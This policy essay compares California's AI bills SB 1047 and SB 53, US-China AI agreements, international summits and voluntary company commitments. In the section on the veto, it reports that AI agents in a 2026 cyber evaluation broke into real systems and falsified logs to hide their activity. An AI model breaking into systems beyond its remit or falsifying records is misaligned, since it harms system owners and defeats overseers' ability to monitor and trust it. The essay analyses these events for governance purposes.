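SB 1047 and SB 53 both applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047 covered only those that also cost over $100 million to train, while SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it aimed to prevent | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
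| Safety plan | Required before training, with protection against theft and a way to shut the model down | Developers must publish a plan and follow it, but largely decide what it contains |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of such harm was unreasonable | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Outside checks | A yearly independent audit from 2026 | None required |
| Incidents | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | Report to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
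| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Opponents argued that rules for AI safety belonged in federal law, and that a developer who published a model's weights might be punished for what other people did with them. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

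In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. He thought a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. But that objection also applies to SB 53, which uses the same compute figure and also ignores how people use a model. The likelier reason he signed SB 53 is that it requires much less. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the largest fine for a first violation would have been $10 million under SB 1047, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

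SB 53 faced weaker opposition than the first attempt. Trade associations still objected, but Anthropic endorsed the bill before the final vote, and OpenAI and Meta reacted mildly once it became law. Most large developers had already promised to publish safety plans, so the law largely required them to keep that promise.

### The expert report

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academics to advise him on what to do instead. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly argued against the bill. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. It set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill.

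They did argue that officials need not wait for observed harm before acting, because evidence for a policy can also come from modelling, adversarial testing and historical comparisons. They used the early internet to show that design choices made at the start are hard to change later, which is half of Collingridge's dilemma. They argued for disclosure by citing the tobacco industry and oil companies' climate research, since companies in both industries knew more about the harm than they told the public.

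These cases are evidence that a company can know of a danger and keep quiet, which is enough to justify a duty to disclose. They would be weak evidence that most companies hide dangers, because the tobacco and oil companies are famous for having done so. Bommasani and colleagues looked at failures and, briefly, at regulation that worked well.

California's SB 53 follows much of the advice in "The California Report on Frontier AI Policy". The report recommended incident reporting, protection for employees who raise concerns, and thresholds that can adapt over time. The law includes the first two, but a state agency can only recommend changes to the thresholds, which the legislature would then have to pass. The report also recommended third-party evaluation, but the legislature dropped an audit requirement before passing the bill. The omission is odd because the tobacco and oil cases suggest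 that a company's own account of its risks may not be reliable.

| Case question | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable warning | Partly: mostly forecasts | Yes: developers were themselves preparing stronger safeguards for biology |
| Interest in restraint | Weak among most developers | Stronger: most had promised to publish safety plans |
| Number of parties needed | Few | Few |
| Terms acceptable to rivals | No: developers who published weights feared the liability | Mostly |
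| Compliance that can be checked | Yes, through audits | Partly, through published documents and employees |
| Bearable cost at that date | No, in Newsom's view | Yes |
| Result | Vetoed | Became law |

The number of parties did not change, so it cannot explain why only SB 53 became law. Compliance became harder to check, which may have helped the bill pass, much as the absence of inspections made it easier for governments to sign the Biological Weapons Convention. The expert report may have changed Newsom's mind, or only given him a respectable reason to sign a milder bill. His office's records from 2025 would be the best evidence on this.

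### Was the veto a missed opportunity?

The governor could have signed SB 1047 on the day he vetoed it, so this alternative is easy to specify and certainly passes the feasibility test for a missed opportunity. It is harder to tell whether the law would have made any difference to the incidents of 2026.

SB 1047 probably would not have prevented these incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face caused far less damage than the bill's $500 million threshold, and OpenAI could have argued that its precautions were reasonable. But the bill might have sped up disclosure, because developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident that clearly increased the risk of mass harm. It specifically listed models acting in ways no user had requested.

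The definition in SB 53 is narrower. Loss of control over a model counts only if somebody is injured or killed. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. They were in a cyber evaluation at the time, so lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI had to report the incident.

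The claim that the veto delayed disclosure is therefore plausible but modest. Without the veto, California's attorney general might have heard about such incidents within days. But Australian officials, who learned of the access to their Medicare portal only after 84 days, would still have depended on California to tell them.

SB 53 also allows a developer to weaken its safety plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law can make a retreat like Anthropic's in February 2026 easier to see, but it cannot prevent one.

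### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. They issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks before President Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports.

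The nuclear statement was a small diplomatic advance. That spring an American official had urged China and Russia to match a promise that the United States, Britain and France had already made, and China now came close to doing so. But the statement probably changed nobody's conduct, since neither the United States nor China is known to have planned to let a machine launch its missiles. Neither can verify that the other is complying, because that would require access to the other's nuclear command systems.

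The September 2026 agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel was broader. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as expecting the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as expecting it "in November 2026". The two governments also did not settle on a name for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese account still called it AI.

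By then, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already held the first AI dialogue as part of trade talks in New York, according to a commerce ministry spokesman quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Putting trade negotiators in charge gives the subject the attention of people close to both presidents, but it also means that a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt talks about safety.

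Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and probably employ technical staff to judge severity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and says that anything affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

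### The November meetings

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent's account of what they agreed about military AI is ambiguous. In the CNBC interview reported by AsiaOne, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but then spoke only of major military operations. An automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles would violate the first rule but not the second. Centrum.cz raises a similar question, whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

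The Chinese account is even vaguer. The version in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", with no mention of weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

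UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* reports that Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi would work on reasonable rules for AI. The next day he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

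The more practical work was supposed to happen in the dialogue. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, Abiri proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system. That subject is more demanding because agreeing on requirements would restrict both countries' companies, whereas sharing methods would require little sacrifice.

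UDN, a Taiwanese news site, reported that both governments had confirmed the next session for 27 November. It is not yet clear whether officials met that day or what they agreed, so for now the dialogue counts only as a commitment.

| Case question | Nuclear weapons statement, November 2024 | Incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable warning | Yes, in general terms | Yes: agents had broken into real systems |
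| Interest in restraint | Yes | Yes for avoiding a misunderstanding; doubtful for limiting capabilities |
| Number of parties needed | Two | Two governments, but companies must tell them about incidents |
| Terms acceptable to rivals | Yes: neither side gave up a weapon | Yes: neither side gave up a capability |
| Compliance that can be checked | No | Partly: a government that hid an incident might later be found out |
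| Bearable cost at that date | Yes | Yes |
| Result | A statement, with no known change in conduct | Plans for a channel; no evidence yet that anyone has used it |

These agreements show that the two governments can agree when they lose nothing by it, but they are little evidence of whether either would accept a limit on AI development. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the two countries can agree on, given their relationship. He believes the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to think it can catch up. He still thinks the talks are useful because they could help each side understand the risks.

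### Summits and company promises

Larger meetings have also produced more commitments than changes in conduct. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but it set no limits on AI. Britain and the United States did each found an institute to test AI models, and in 2024 the institutes examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This was a change in practice, because governments had previously relied almost entirely on the developers' own tests.

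At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four more, made a more specific promise to publish safety plans before the next summit. Each company would specify in its plan which risks it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the intolerable level.

METR counted twelve companies with published plans in March 2025, a month after the deadline. The Seoul summit probably deserves some credit, since only a few developers had such plans before it. But a published plan does not guarantee compliance. Google released the Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety report on it only about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

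The promise to stop has held up less well than the promise to publish. Anthropic made the promise to stop in Seoul, but in February 2026 it weakened its own pledge to pause. The Seoul commitments set no penalty for such a change and let each company choose its own limits.

Later summits moved away from safety, as their names suggest. The Bletchley meeting was an "AI Safety Summit", Paris held an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, and New Delhi held an "AI Impact Summit" a year later. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the British institute Chatham House, describes a similar change in the European Union, where industry pressure and fear of an American backlash have turned attention from safety to competitiveness.

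The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to meet in Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue includes countries left out of earlier talks, but it is a forum for discussion, not treaty negotiation, and it excludes military uses. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that any existing international body has the power or technical skill to handle a global AI crisis.

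### After the July 2026 break-ins

From July 2026, it was public knowledge that AI agents had broken into real systems. The government response is a rough test of whether a visible incident leads to binding rules.

Some of the strongest calls for restraint came from the industry itself. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This was the only proposal that a company could carry out without its rivals, which suggests that the coordination problem behind the 2023 pause letter remained.

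President Trump was reluctant in September to add AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times. At the end of that month, the Associated Press reported that he and the leaders of six technology companies had signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

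Companies' record on earlier promises to the White House gives some idea of what to expect from the new accord. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the commitments they had made since 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. They could score only what companies had disclosed, so some companies may have protected their weights better than their scores suggest. The new accord will be just as hard to check unless its auditors publish their findings.

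By November, Trump's position was less consistent. At the Shenzhen summit, he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that might stifle the technology, and soon afterward he announced the joint guardrails with Xi, according to VOA. KJZZ links the announcement to political trouble at home, including technology outages that had led him to replace the White House cyber director. If that is right, visible damage influenced what he said but had not yet led to a rule.

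Congress had not passed a law in response either. Late in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more warnings lawmakers needed before they regulated the industry, and called for a pause in advanced AI development. AsiaOne reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department took a binding measure against a rival, further restricting China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. This followed a spying scandal around the chip maker Nvidia, so it is not obvious that the break-ins prompted it.

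The break-ins led to no binding federal rules for American developers within about four months. That is a short time for legislation, but governments can act in that time if they feel enough urgency. They adopted a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986.

### Does action need a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI rules may be possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore, and they use Chernobyl as one example. They attribute the difficulty to governments' interests rather than a lack of foresight. The United States has little reason to accept international limits on companies that it can regulate itself, and China will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights. A crisis could change this by forcing governments to decide quickly and making it harder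 for opponents to block an agreement.

The paper examines three crises in detail. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international rules for banks. After the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, governments strengthened their cyber security agencies. Their response to COVID-19 was much more disjointed, and the paper treats this as a warning that a crisis alone is not enough.

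Preparation also helped after Chernobyl. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published accident-reporting guidelines in 1985, so the negotiators had a text to start from. A wider treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations took until 1994. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on which risks are unacceptable, and give their AI institutes a formal role in emergencies.

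Their advice is sensible whether or not action requires a crisis, but their evidence that it does is weaker. They studied what followed crises, which cannot show how often governments act without one. Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, and biologists paused their experiments before anyone was hurt. California passed SB 53 before the break-ins, and Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons without an accident to prompt it. A crisis is clearly unnecessary for measures like these, which required little sacrifice, but it may still be necessary for measures that require more.

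The claim is also hard to test, because nobody has said how much damage inaction must cause. If the 2026 break-ins lead to no treaty, someone who believes a crisis is needed can reply that the damage was too small. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that competition had stalled American and Chinese discussions of global AI rules. The September agreement came after the break-ins, which fits their theory, but the two governments had also held talks in 2024 without any such incident. Records of the negotiations could show whether American or Chinese officials cited the break-ins as a reason to agree.

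The risk of waiting for a crisis also depends on the capability. Governments could still change the rules and repair the damage after an AI-assisted attack on a bank, but they could do much less after someone used AI to start a pandemic. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expects mistakes by military AI to keep killing people until a catastrophic error forces governments to reconsider. He told VOA that researchers should work out beforehand how such errors could start or worsen a war.

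Supporters of informal diplomacy think experts can build some of the necessary trust before a crisis. They usually cite the Pugwash conferences, where American, Soviet and other scientists met privately from 1957. People who attended later advised their governments on arms control, including the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Chinese and Western AI scientists have held similar meetings. In 2024 they agreed in Beijing on several things AI systems should never do, such as copy themselves without human approval.

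It is hard to measure how much such meetings achieve. The test ban and the first direct line between Washington and Moscow both came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, so the scientists may have supplied ideas that governments used only once they were frightened. If so, informal diplomacy prepares governments to act in a crisis rather than getting them to act without one. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend private channels and expert networks for much the same reason.

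### Why a promise may not reassure a rival

Even leaders who sincerely want restraint may have trouble convincing a rival, because a government that plans to cheat can make the same promise. Political scientists call a step a "costly signal" if most insincere governments would lose too much by taking it.

Suppose American officials think there is a 40% chance that China would keep to a limit on AI training. If China would promise to keep it in either case, the promise tells them nothing, and the estimate stays at 40%. Suppose instead that China takes a costly step, such as opening its data centres to inspectors. If a sincere government would do so 90% of the time and an insincere one only 20% of the time, the estimate rises to

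(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75%.

This works only if the step is hard to fake. If an insincere government could show inspectors some data centres while training a model in others, it might take the step 80% of the time, and the estimate would rise only to about 43%. AI restraint is easy to fake in this way because outsiders cannot readily tell whether a developer has stopped training or is training in secret.

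A new president can also abandon American promises, as Trump did when he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. In November, Chinese officials heard about joint guardrails in the same week that the United States tightened its chip restrictions. Those restrictions may be justified, but they make it harder to persuade China that American proposals for restraint aren't meant to preserve an American lead.

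The incident channel gives governments a modest way to send a signal that is credible because sending it hurts the sender. A government that reported a serious failure by one of its own companies before the other side discovered it would embarrass itself and reveal a weakness. The other government could then check the report against its own computer logs. Triolo told VOA that the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. That is difficult here because a report detailed enough to be convincing might also help the recipient carry out an attack.
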